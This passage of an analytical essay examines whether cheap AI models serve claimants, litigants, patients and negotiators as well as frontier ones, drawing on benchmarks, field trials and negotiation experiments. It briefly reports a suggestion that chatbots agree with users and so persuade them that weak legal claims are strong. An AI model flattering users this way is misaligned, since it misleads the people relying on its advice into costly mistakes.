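$$\frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{s}{n}, \quad R = \min\left(\frac{s}{K}, 1\right)$$

A model that makes 12 claims, nine of which match a reference answer containing ten, scores 0.82.

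Small open-weight models did about as well as much larger closed ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had the highest average score, 0.87. Qwen3-32B scored 0.83 and ChatGPT 5.2 scored 0.81. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84, but it also graded the answers, which may have inflated its score.

Each model's answers varied in quality. ChatGPT 5.2's median score was 0.96, higher than Haiku's 0.92, but very bad answers pulled its average below Haiku's. For advice to claimants, avoiding very bad answers probably matters more than improving the typical one. The models rarely refused to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.4%, and the software that counted refusals wrongly flagged about 0.7% of valid answers as refusals.

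Results on Public Benefits Bench are much less reassuring. It has 459 questions about SNAP, each with about seven criteria from policy experts, and a model's score is the share of criteria its answers meet. Models can search the web and talk with a claimant simulated by GPT-5.5. In the first version, from June 2026, Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 the top score of 71.7%, while the weakest three models scored between 44% and 50%. One of those three was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the top score on GOV.UK questions.

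The 71.7% score means that a typical answer met about five out of seven criteria, although Vals AI describes it as the share of questions answered correctly. An answer that leaves out a warning about card theft misses one criterion, the same as an answer that gives the wrong deadline.

Vals AI has since archived that version as saturated, an odd description of a test on which the best model missed more than a quarter of the criteria. The scores on its successor, version 1.1, ran from 41% to 77% on 12 October 2026:

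| Model | Criteria met | Cost per test | Model's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | $3.95 | 30 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.9% | $7.48 | 48 minutes |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 67.6% | $0.03 | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | $8.85 | 61 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.3% | $1.01 | 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.6% | $2.49 | 31 minutes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% | $0.22 | 3 minutes |
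| Laguna XS.2 | 41.4% | not given | 5 minutes |

These scores aren't comparable with June's. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 62.1% on the first version and 68.1% on the second.

The two tests probably lead to different conclusions about models because they measure different skills. The answer to each CitizenQuery question comes from a single GOV.UK page in plain English, which the models have probably seen in training. A small model that has memorized the page has most of what it needs. SNAP rules differ between states, and sometimes between counties, and Congress has recently changed many of them. To answer SNAP questions, a model has to search well, combine several rules and work out which of them apply to a particular household, so a better model has more room to improve on a weaker one.

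The grading may also have made the CitizenQuery models look more alike than they are. Claude Haiku 4.5 made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference did. If a typical reference answer contains ten claims, Haiku made about 27, and a score of 0.87 means the grader accepted roughly 20 of them as supported by those ten. Some of the 20 presumably repeated the same points, but the grader, an 8-billion-parameter model, may also have accepted claims that the reference didn't support. However, Majithia and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that the grader's judgments agreed well with people's.

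Even on the SNAP test, more expensive models don't reliably give better answers. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at about a three-hundredth of the cost. It scored nine points lower than Claude Opus 5, a difference of less than one criterion per answer. A benefits adviser might reasonably choose MiMo over Opus and spend the savings on checking its answers. But the weakest models missed more than half of the criteria, so some cheap models fall below any sensible threshold.

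### Better questions or better models?

Vals AI also tested models with and without web search and conversation. In version 1.1, the average score was 28% for a single reply without search. Search alone raised it to 33%, conversation alone to 53%, and both together to 58%. Vals AI concludes that asking follow-up questions matters far more than searching the web.

That conclusion is less certain than it appears. In the June version, conversation and search each added only about 7 points. The simulated claimant is also unusually helpful. Its instructions included the points that experts wanted an answer to cover. In the Missouri example, the model asked nothing before giving its first answer, and the simulated claimant then asked a series of precise questions, such as whether checking the balance counts as using the account. Real claimants may not think to ask that, so part of the gain probably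 comes from the claimant's questions rather than the tool's.

Vals AI also says that the bottleneck is data rather than model capability. Missouri's password-protected memos and the poor results on questions about local office procedures support this. But Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by nine points with access to the same public web, so better models still help. An agency that published its rules would help users of every model, including the cheap ones.

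### How GOV.UK Chat improved

A government agency can build a tool around its own guidance. The UK's Government Digital Service announced such a chatbot in May for users of the GOV.UK app (*GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). The app had 563,000 users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). The chatbot answers from 80,000 pages of official guidance. The US government followed in September with America.gov, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources but can't file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026).

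GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% by March 2026. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) credits its data scientists and advances in the underlying models, without saying how much each contributed. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the data scientists read through conversation logs and failed answers, then set six criteria for testing each change. One was groundedness, which requires an answer to stick strictly to the pages the search retrieved.

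The current version uses Anthropic's Claude models. The team also tried open-source models and chose the most accurate option that was fast enough, with smaller models for steps where they suffice. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, so a caseworker could use the tool with a client in the room. The top model on the SNAP test took half an hour of working time, which would be too long for that.

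The 90% figure is strict because assessors count an answer as inaccurate if it covers only part of the question. But it excludes questions the chatbot doesn't answer. After the team let the chatbot ask users to clarify ambiguous questions, it answered 88% of all questions within its scope. If 90% of these answers are accurate, about 79% of people who ask a question within its scope get a fully accurate answer.

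Accuracy may also vary by subject. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, found lower accuracy on tax questions, though in a much smaller sample. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* describes an answer whose first line looked definite, although it later told the user to check whether their income was over a threshold. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), an article on the same tests, describes the tool as helpful for pointing people to the right guidance.

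### New York's failed chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY tested it the next year and received advice that businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. They were also advised that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and the chatbot failed to give the correct minimum wage. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city kept the bot online and warned users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. That warning does little to help a business owner who can't tell which answers are wrong.

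The city improved some of the bot's answers and seems to have restricted which questions it would take. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the bot's foundations cost nearly $600,000 and that the city had taken it down by 4 February.

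It isn't clear how much of the failure was the model's fault. But the minimum wage is published and far easier to find than Missouri's policy on unspent benefits. A short list of test questions would have exposed these errors before launch. GOV.UK Chat went through two and a half years of development and trials before its full release.

### What wrong suggestions do to caseworkers

Gosciak and colleagues tested what happens when a trained person uses a chatbot to help a claimant. They wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, on subjects where official audits had found mistakes, and two experts confirmed each answer. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles, who had about four years of experience on average. These caseworkers help people apply for many programs but don't decide claims.

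Each caseworker answered 45 of the questions. A control group of 31 worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so each person's chatbot had a known accuracy between 53% and 100%.

| Accuracy of chatbot | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
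| 96–100% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, compared with 24 for the middle group of chatbots. Caseworkers with the best chatbots would have scored at least 96% if they had copied every suggestion, but they scored lower. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". It was largest on hard questions, where caseworkers with a perfect chatbot still got only 65% right.

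Users couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it.

The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions using 35 questions that some participants had seen with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right unaided, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 20% with a wrong one. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. That figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy, but it is worrying that a chatbot's errors could lead experienced staff to miss questions they would have got right unaided.

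These were close to ideal conditions for the chatbot. Experts had picked the suggestions, the caseworkers didn't have to write prompts, and every question came with the client's details. The study was inspired by a real chatbot from the company Nava. That chatbot's accuracy fell from 85% on multiple-choice questions to 76% when it had to answer 89 of them in its own words.

### Two trials closer to real work

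Nava also tested its chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations in Los Angeles County (Chen, Esposito and colleagues, *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time. The chatbot seemed to reduce the effort of learning rules, but the sample was too small to confirm this.

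Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists the reasons staff gave for not using the chatbot. A more capable model would fix almost none of the problems they described. Some rarely needed the chatbot and forgot it existed, while others already knew the answer or preferred official websites. Staff also wanted local information, such as nearby shelters, and a date on each answer to show that the rules were current.

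In Colorado, a Stanford team tested a small model on a different task, deciding what else to ask before ruling on an unemployment benefits claim. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 46,000 examples from past claims. They chose open-weight models because claimants' records had to stay inside the agency's computing system. The tool suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the worker or the former employer.

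Eight adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts for old cases. All eight said the tool was useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers who didn't know which drafts were written with AI showed no clear preference for those drafts.

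Two adjudicators said the tool often found topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote without it, and with it their drafts caught up in quality with their colleagues'. This fits the idea that the tool helps weaker or less experienced staff most, but two people are too few to establish it.

Reviewers also tended to prefer the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. But adjudicators in the trial who worked without AI beat the old questionnaires by a wider margin, 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average or had more time. Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to be more valuable during a backlog, when agencies hire inexperienced staff in a hurry, but the trial didn't test that, or whether a larger model would have done better.

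### How accurate does the advice have to be?

For a caseworker, the answer depends on how well they would do alone. Let *u* be the caseworker's accuracy unaided, *r* their accuracy after a right suggestion and *w* their accuracy after a wrong one. The chatbot improves their average accuracy if it is right more often than

$$\frac{u - w}{r - w}$$

On the 35 questions in the Los Angeles experiment, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion (*u*), 73% with a right one (*r*) and 20% with a wrong one (*w*), so a chatbot that was right only 34% of the time would leave accuracy unchanged. The threshold is higher for easy questions. If caseworkers get 80% of these right on their own, a right suggestion raises this to 90%, and a wrong one cuts it by two-thirds, to 27%, the chatbot has to be right 84% of the time to avoid lowering their accuracy. A mediocre tool is therefore best kept for unfamiliar questions.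 For general use by caseworkers, a tool that is right 80–90% of the time gives most of the available benefit, and Nava's chatbot is already near that range.

Someone who takes advice straight from a chatbot has less protection. If a claimant relies on five answers to prepare a claim, and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. Raising that chance to 90% requires about 98% accuracy on each answer. Incomplete answers count as failures in GOV.UK Chat's 90% figure, so its rate of harmful errors is presumably lower than 10%, but the published figures don't separate harmful errors from incomplete answers.

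The 98% target counts all mistakes as equally bad. If a tool wrongly tells someone they may qualify, they waste an afternoon on an application that the agency turns down, but if it wrongly tells them they don't qualify, they may never apply, and nobody will find the mistake. Wrong advice about what to report, such as telling someone not to report a cash gift, can leave them owing the agency money.

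A service can use a less accurate tool if the tool tells people to apply when their eligibility is in doubt and to report changes when they aren't sure whether they need to, and leaves it to a person to tell anyone they are ineligible. Officials also make many mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite government data showing that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, so the tool should also tell anyone who has been refused how to appeal.

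## Does AI help people in legal disputes with a better-equipped opponent?

A benefits agency usually gains little when a claimant's chatbot makes a mistake, but a company facing a lawsuit may gain a lot when its opponent's chatbot does. Even so, much of the work in a legal dispute happens before the company can react.

Someone with a legal problem first has to learn their rights, fill in the right forms and meet the deadlines. For these steps, a tool only has to reach the threshold. Finding precedents, the earlier court decisions that support a claim, is partly a contest, because the opponent will look for decisions that support its own side. After that, the opponent responds to everything the person does, attacking their arguments and basing its settlement offers on how well it thinks they can argue their case.

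Early steps in a dispute, such as learning that a defence exists, can matter a great deal. By 1973, tenants in Detroit had gained new defences against eviction, for example when the landlord had broken the lease. A study cited in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) found that tenants raised them in only 3% of cases, although many probably could have, and that landlords got everything they asked for in 97%. Those tenants could have learned about the defences from even a small model.

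### What repeat players have besides lawyers

Galanter's essay is about why some parties keep winning even when the law treats both sides alike. He divides parties into one-shotters, such as an injured driver, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, such as an insurance company, who go often, and he lists nine advantages that repeat players have. The right-hand column is a rough judgment of what an AI tool could do for a one-shotter.

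| Advantage of the repeat player | What an AI tool could offer |
|---|---|
| Writes the contract and builds a record before any dispute | Explain the contract, and remind the person to keep evidence |
| Has expertise and low costs for starting each case | Much of this |
| Knows the court's staff | Nothing |
| Has a reputation to back up its threats | Very little |
| Can risk losing some cases to gain more over many | Nothing for someone with one case |
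| Lobbies for favourable rules | Help with writing to legislators |
| Settles cases that might set a bad precedent and fights the rest | Nothing for someone with one case |
| Knows which rules make a difference in practice | Some of this, if it has records of past cases |
| Can pay to get favourable rules applied | Help with paperwork |

Legal expertise is valuable. Galanter cites research showing that injured drivers with lawyers recovered money more often, and recovered more of it, than those without. But a better lawyer or a better model doesn't change what the opponent has at stake. Car manufacturers in the 1960s could justify spending $40,000 of lawyers' time fighting a dealer's claim they could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would help them against every other dealer.

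Evidence is another problem. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) quotes a 1995 opinion by Judge Richard Posner about a worker who alleged that he was fired because of his race and age. Posner wrote that the worker hadn't presented enough evidence, perhaps because he couldn't afford to. A chatbot can draft a request for the employer's records, but it can't get a reluctant colleague to testify.

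As Grossman and colleagues point out, Galanter thought one-shotters could gain many of the same advantages as repeat players with the support of organizations or lawyers who regularly handle similar cases. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary of his essay, reports his conclusion that organizing the weaker parties is the reform most likely to lead to others. A tenants' union that ran one tool for all its members could record what each landlord had offered before and choose a good case to take to court. But professional ethics forbid a lawyer from sacrificing one client's case to help others, and the union's members would presumably expect the same protection.

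### A trial with legal aid lawyers

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people up to two months of access to paid AI tools. Participants mostly used the tools for lower-risk work such as summarizing, writing first drafts, doing preliminary research and translating legal language into plain English. Afterwards, 90% said they were more productive, but according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*, only a quarter reported a medium or high gain.

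These are the participants' own estimates, and everyone in the trial had AI, so it can't show how much the tools helped compared with working without them. Some participants, chosen at random, also got "concierge" support, including office hours and examples from colleagues, and they did significantly better than the others on a range of measures. An advice charity may therefore get more from spending on help with using a model than on a stronger model. The survey measured lawyers' productivity, so it can't show whether clients won more cases.

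### People who sue without a lawyer

Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts were doing badly long before chatbots. They lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. ("Pro se" is the legal term for representing oneself.)

Far more people now represent themselves in federal civil cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented cases made up about 11% of federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' cases, for nearly two decades, then rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The increase was in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is explaining clearly what happened in the first document, and there was almost none in patent cases.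 Chatbots became available to everyone at the same time, so there is no comparison group without them, but the timing and pattern are hard to explain without AI.

The results of these cases have barely changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days of filing, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before the arrival of AI and 63% afterwards, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. But because there were more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the people who settled probably got money or a concession that they would never have asked for without AI, although the data don't include the settlement terms.

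Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for signs of AI in complaints, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that people had written without a court form, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with strong signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 for the others. Among cases that reached a judgment, the flagged ones won no more often, but there were only 47 of them, with three wins, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

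These findings are compatible, because AI could both improve complaints and draw in people with weaker cases. The two effects could cancel out in the overall figures while AI-written complaints still do worse than the rest. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may persuade people that a weak claim is strong. Timing could explain some of the gap too. AI use has grown quickly, so flagged cases are newer on average, and quick dismissals are overrepresented among the new cases that have already ended. Detection is also imperfect, since some complaints from before ChatGPT have the same features.

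Most of these complaints need specific facts more than they need citations. A federal complaint has to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and Cohen-Sasson argues that language models are better at writing fluent legal prose than at drawing those facts from someone's own circumstances. As in the tests of benefits advice, a tool that asks good questions might help more than one that cites more cases. A stronger model may be better at asking those questions, or at telling someone frankly that they will probably lose, but neither study has data on which model any litigant used.

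The people who benefit aren't mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose filing fee the court waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a software engineering manager at Google who has had some early success with AI-drafted lawsuits.

### Citations to cases that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, or cite real ones for rulings they don't contain. Neither Cohen-Sasson nor Shah and Levy checked whether the citations in their complaints were real, though Shah and Levy plan to. Even a low error rate would be serious. At six citations per thousand words, a 5,000-word complaint has 30. If each citation independently has a 1% chance of being invented, there is a 26% chance that at least one is. At 3%, the chance is 60%.

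The person who signs the filing takes the risk. In New York, people without lawyers also have the duties that come with signing a court document, and a court may sanction them if they haven't checked it properly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that there appears to be no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents.

Checking that a case exists is much easier than writing a good argument. A program can look up each citation in a database of court decisions and remove any that aren't there, so a small model with this check may be safer than a frontier model without it. Working out whether a real case supports the argument is harder, and the other side's lawyers will check this.

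### Insurers' denials and patients' appeals

In health insurance, both sides of a dispute may use AI. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of 93 large US health insurers used AI for some part of their operations. Doctors increasingly use AI to prepare requests and appeals, and startups offer it to patients.

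Suppose an insurer's software denies a $200 claim because a form was missing. The patient's tool explains the denial letter, finds the appeal deadline and drafts a request for the doctor's records. When the appeal arrives, the insurer reviews its own decision, perhaps with software that looks for gaps in the paperwork. If it refuses again, the patient may be able to take the case to an independent reviewer, whom the insurer then has to convince. But the insurer can still rewrite the terms of next year's plan, which is one of the advantages Galanter describes.

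Patients appeal very few denied insurance claims. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied 85 million in-network claims, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials, and insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of the denials that were appealed. Out of every 100,000 denied claims, patients appealed about 310 and won about 110. They took at least 5,881 cases to independent review that year.

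People who appeal health insurance denials often win. Healthcare Dive reports on a study of about 51,000 appeals in New York State, in which independent reviewers overturned 38% of appealed denials in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US insurance program for older people, more than 80% of appealed denials are eventually overturned.

The study didn't investigate what caused the rise in New York, so it doesn't show that AI was responsible. Insurers may have been making more bad decisions. The reviewers may also have seen information that the insurer hadn't, as the researchers acknowledge in ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says*. In that case, a medical record the insurer lacked may have won the appeal, regardless of how well the patient argued.

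For patients as a group, appealing at all probably matters much more than the strength of the model. At the HealthCare.gov appeal rate, a model whose letters won every appeal would raise the number of successful appeals from 110 to 310 per 100,000 denials. If ten times as many people appealed and the success rate halved, about 550 would win. The new appeals would probably be weaker on average, since many denials are correct or concern duplicate claims, but an overall success rate of 10% would still produce 310 successful appeals.

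Getting people to appeal a health insurance decision doesn't take a frontier model, because a small one can explain the letter they received and tell them they can go to an independent reviewer. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* says that few patients appeal, partly because they can't understand these letters, and KFF found that only 34% of people with Marketplace plans knew about the option of independent review.

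The startups' own results wouldn't settle the question. Claimable, for example, uses a language model trained on insurance law and medical literature to write appeals. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, the company sometimes also sends the appeals to executives, politicians and journalists, so an insurer may give in because it is worried about press coverage. A better test would randomly assign patients to be offered no help, a small model's letter or a frontier model's letter, then count how many in each group appealed and how many won.

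### Do cheap replies cancel out cheap filings?

If AI makes it easier for people to write appeals, it will also help insurers and employers reject them. Insurers and employers could answer every AI-written letter with a better one, which would leave people with more paperwork and no better chance of winning than before.

This is a good objection when both sides would have fought anyway. It works less well against people who would otherwise have given up, because they were winning nothing. An appeal is worth making if

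$$pV > c$$

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is the amount at stake and *c* is the cost of appealing. Suppose the patient with the $200 claim has a 35% chance and values their time at $20 an hour. The appeal is worth $70 on average. If it takes five hours, it costs $100 and they don't bother. If AI cuts the work to half an hour, it costs $10 and they appeal. An insurer that used AI to write better replies might reduce the chance of winning to 20%, but the appeal would still be worth $40. The chance would have to fall below 5% before the patient gave up again.

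Making the patient do more work would be a better tactic for the insurer. If the patient had a 20% chance of winning, demands for documents that took another two hours to get would bring the cost of the appeal to $50, and it would not be worth pursuing. A stronger model won't help much if the patient has to spend those hours on the phone to a hospital, but a legal limit on what insurers can demand would.

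The risks are greater in court, since a federal lawsuit costs $405 to file. Shah and Levy also found some evidence of escalation. They counted the entries on each case's docket, the court's record of filings, orders and hearings. Entries in the first 180 days rose by 38% per self-represented case and by 23% per case with lawyers. They warn that this could become an arms race. But the 23% rise comes from separate cases, not from the opponents of self-represented people, so it doesn't show that companies are responding to AI-written lawsuits with more filings. It may only mean that lawyers use AI as well.

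Some companies are facing more legal work. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that self-represented employment lawsuits rose 49% in 2025, according to a law firm that acts for employers. In *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), Colbert, who worked at a defence firm in Minneapolis, describes longer complaints and more motions that looked professional but were legally unsound.

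Judges have to read everything litigants file. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 2.6 times as many early docket entries per court as before AI, while the number of judges had hardly changed. Cases weren't taking longer yet, but if they start to, the delay will hurt people with good claims most, because a company can usually wait longer for a decision than someone who has lost their job.

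Large numbers of claims can also put pressure on an institution. Galanter quotes a lawyer for the poor who said that a welfare department could buy off one client without changing anything, but a thousand cases would force it to change how it treated everyone. That worked because each case took up officials' time. If an insurer's software can reject a thousand appeals for a few dollars, the pressure disappears, unless patients can take them to an independent reviewer and the insurer has to pay for each review.

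## What does a weaker AI agent lose when it bargains with a stronger one?

In the federal cases that Shah and Levy studied, people without lawyers settled far more often than they won. If AI agents negotiate such settlements, there may be no judge or independent reviewer to check whether one of them gave away too much.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real money and goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In December 2025, the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their AI agents then traded with one another for a week on Slack, the office chat system, without asking anyone to approve a deal.

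Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market was real. Its agents all used Opus, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees didn't learn which market was real until they had filled in a survey.

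People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. From the 161 items that sold in more than one market, Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user 12–13% of the mean price. At about five deals a person, that comes to roughly $13, plus the value of the missing deals. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent, to the same buyer.

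People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the middle, participants rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. When they compared the two results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. This comparison is weaker evidence than the ratings. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus's results for the difference to stand out from chance, so a moderate preference could easily have gone undetected.

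The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues at one company, and nobody had designed an agent to exploit the others. A landlord's agent might bargain much harder. But Anthropic notes that the price differences could be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. It also matters that both models were versions of Claude.

### Does the higher-ranked model always win?

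In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller made a product for $30 a unit and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

In one set of tests, the two sides used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its weaker sibling GPT-5-mini in every combination. The table gives the buyer's share of the combined profit:

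| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 seller | GPT-5-mini seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

As in Project Deal, the stronger model did better as both buyer and seller. But a buyer facing GPT-5.2 gained only 2.7 percentage points by upgrading to GPT-5.2 too. A seller who upgraded gained 6.7 points against the weaker buyer and 14.4 against the stronger one.

The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in *The Automated but Risky Game*, where agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 points when the buyer used GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when the seller used GPT-3.5. Sellers with weak agents received 7–14% less than in sales where both sides used the strong model DeepSeek-R1, while weak agents cost buyers only 1–2%. The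 average sale was worth $1.4 million, so these percentages probably depend mostly on a few expensive properties.

Even a 2% loss for buyers is large compared with the discounts they could win. DeepSeek-R1 got only 6.1% off the retail price when it bought from itself, and GPT-3.5 got 3.0%. Still, if the pattern holds outside these experiments, a tenant negotiating rent would gain less from having an agent as capable as the other side's than someone selling their own work would.

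Liang and Xu also had the three companies' top models bargain with one another. As sellers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% of the profit, GPT-5.2 kept 43.3% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3%. But when Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the two sides together captured 98.7% of the available profit, slightly more than when GPT-5.2 did the same. Qwen3-Max also took more as a buyer, about 60% compared with 54.7% for GPT-5.2. A single Elo-style rating can't describe a model that buys well and sells badly.

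Project Deal couldn't have shown this, because it compared two models from the same family. Someone who took it as advice to get the highest-ranked model might choose one that bargains poorly in the role they need it for. But all three of these models were flagships, so Liang and Xu's tests show that models of similar capability can divide money very unevenly. They don't show that a weak model from one company can bargain on equal terms with a strong one from another.

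Other evidence suggests that it often can't. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations over Craigslist and Amazon goods, using five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. OpenAI's o3 ranked first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second as both buyers and sellers, while the order of the other three depended on the role.

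Bergemann and colleagues measured how the buyer and seller split the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The buyer's share ran from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. Flash conceded faster than any other buyer but still closed the fewest deals.

Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. Where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained, buyers got about 67% of the profit when they were the more patient side and about 26% when the seller was. That difference is much larger than any model upgrade produced. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. It costs a tenant nothing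 to tell an agent to be patient, but the landlord's agent may not know or believe that the tenant's agent is patient, and Liang and Xu didn't test that case.

### Deals that lose money

An agent can get a poor share of the gains or, worse, agree to a deal that leaves its user poorer than no deal at all. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject loss-making contracts, but when each model bargained with itself, the weakest of the three tiers still produced them in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the top.

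Both sides used the same model, so these losses were not caused by a stronger opponent. The weak models were below the capability threshold for the task, and a user could fix that without matching the other side's model. The threshold may not be very high. Two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all the bad contracts, with rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the bottom tier, does reason and had a rate of 2.9%. The middle tier included a small model, Qwen3-32B.

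How well GPT-4o-mini does also depends heavily on what it has to work out. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, it exceeded the buyer's budget only 0.36% of the time, less often than any of the other eight models, including o3. Staying within a budget means comparing two numbers. Liang and Xu's buyers had to estimate their revenue from uncertain demand before they could tell whether a payment was too high, and 79% of the errors came from buyers who overestimated that revenue.

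A strong opponent can make a weaker agent more likely to accept a losing deal. Bergemann and colleagues included cases in which no price could benefit both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of these cases on average, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5% of its negotiations with o3. o3 never sold at a loss when the buyer was also o3. A model that stays within its user's limits in tests against weaker opponents may still break them against a stronger one.

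### Knowing what the other side wants

A landlord's agent that learned a tenant had to move by Friday could use that fact to push the tenant into a much worse deal. But the models in recent tests were surprisingly bad at using such knowledge.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, with ten terms such as price, colour and warranty. In some trials they gave the seller's agent a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. A skilled seller would have conceded terms the buyer valued in return for a higher price. The agent's written reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it mostly made concessions without getting anything in return. On a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 with the list, while the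 buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

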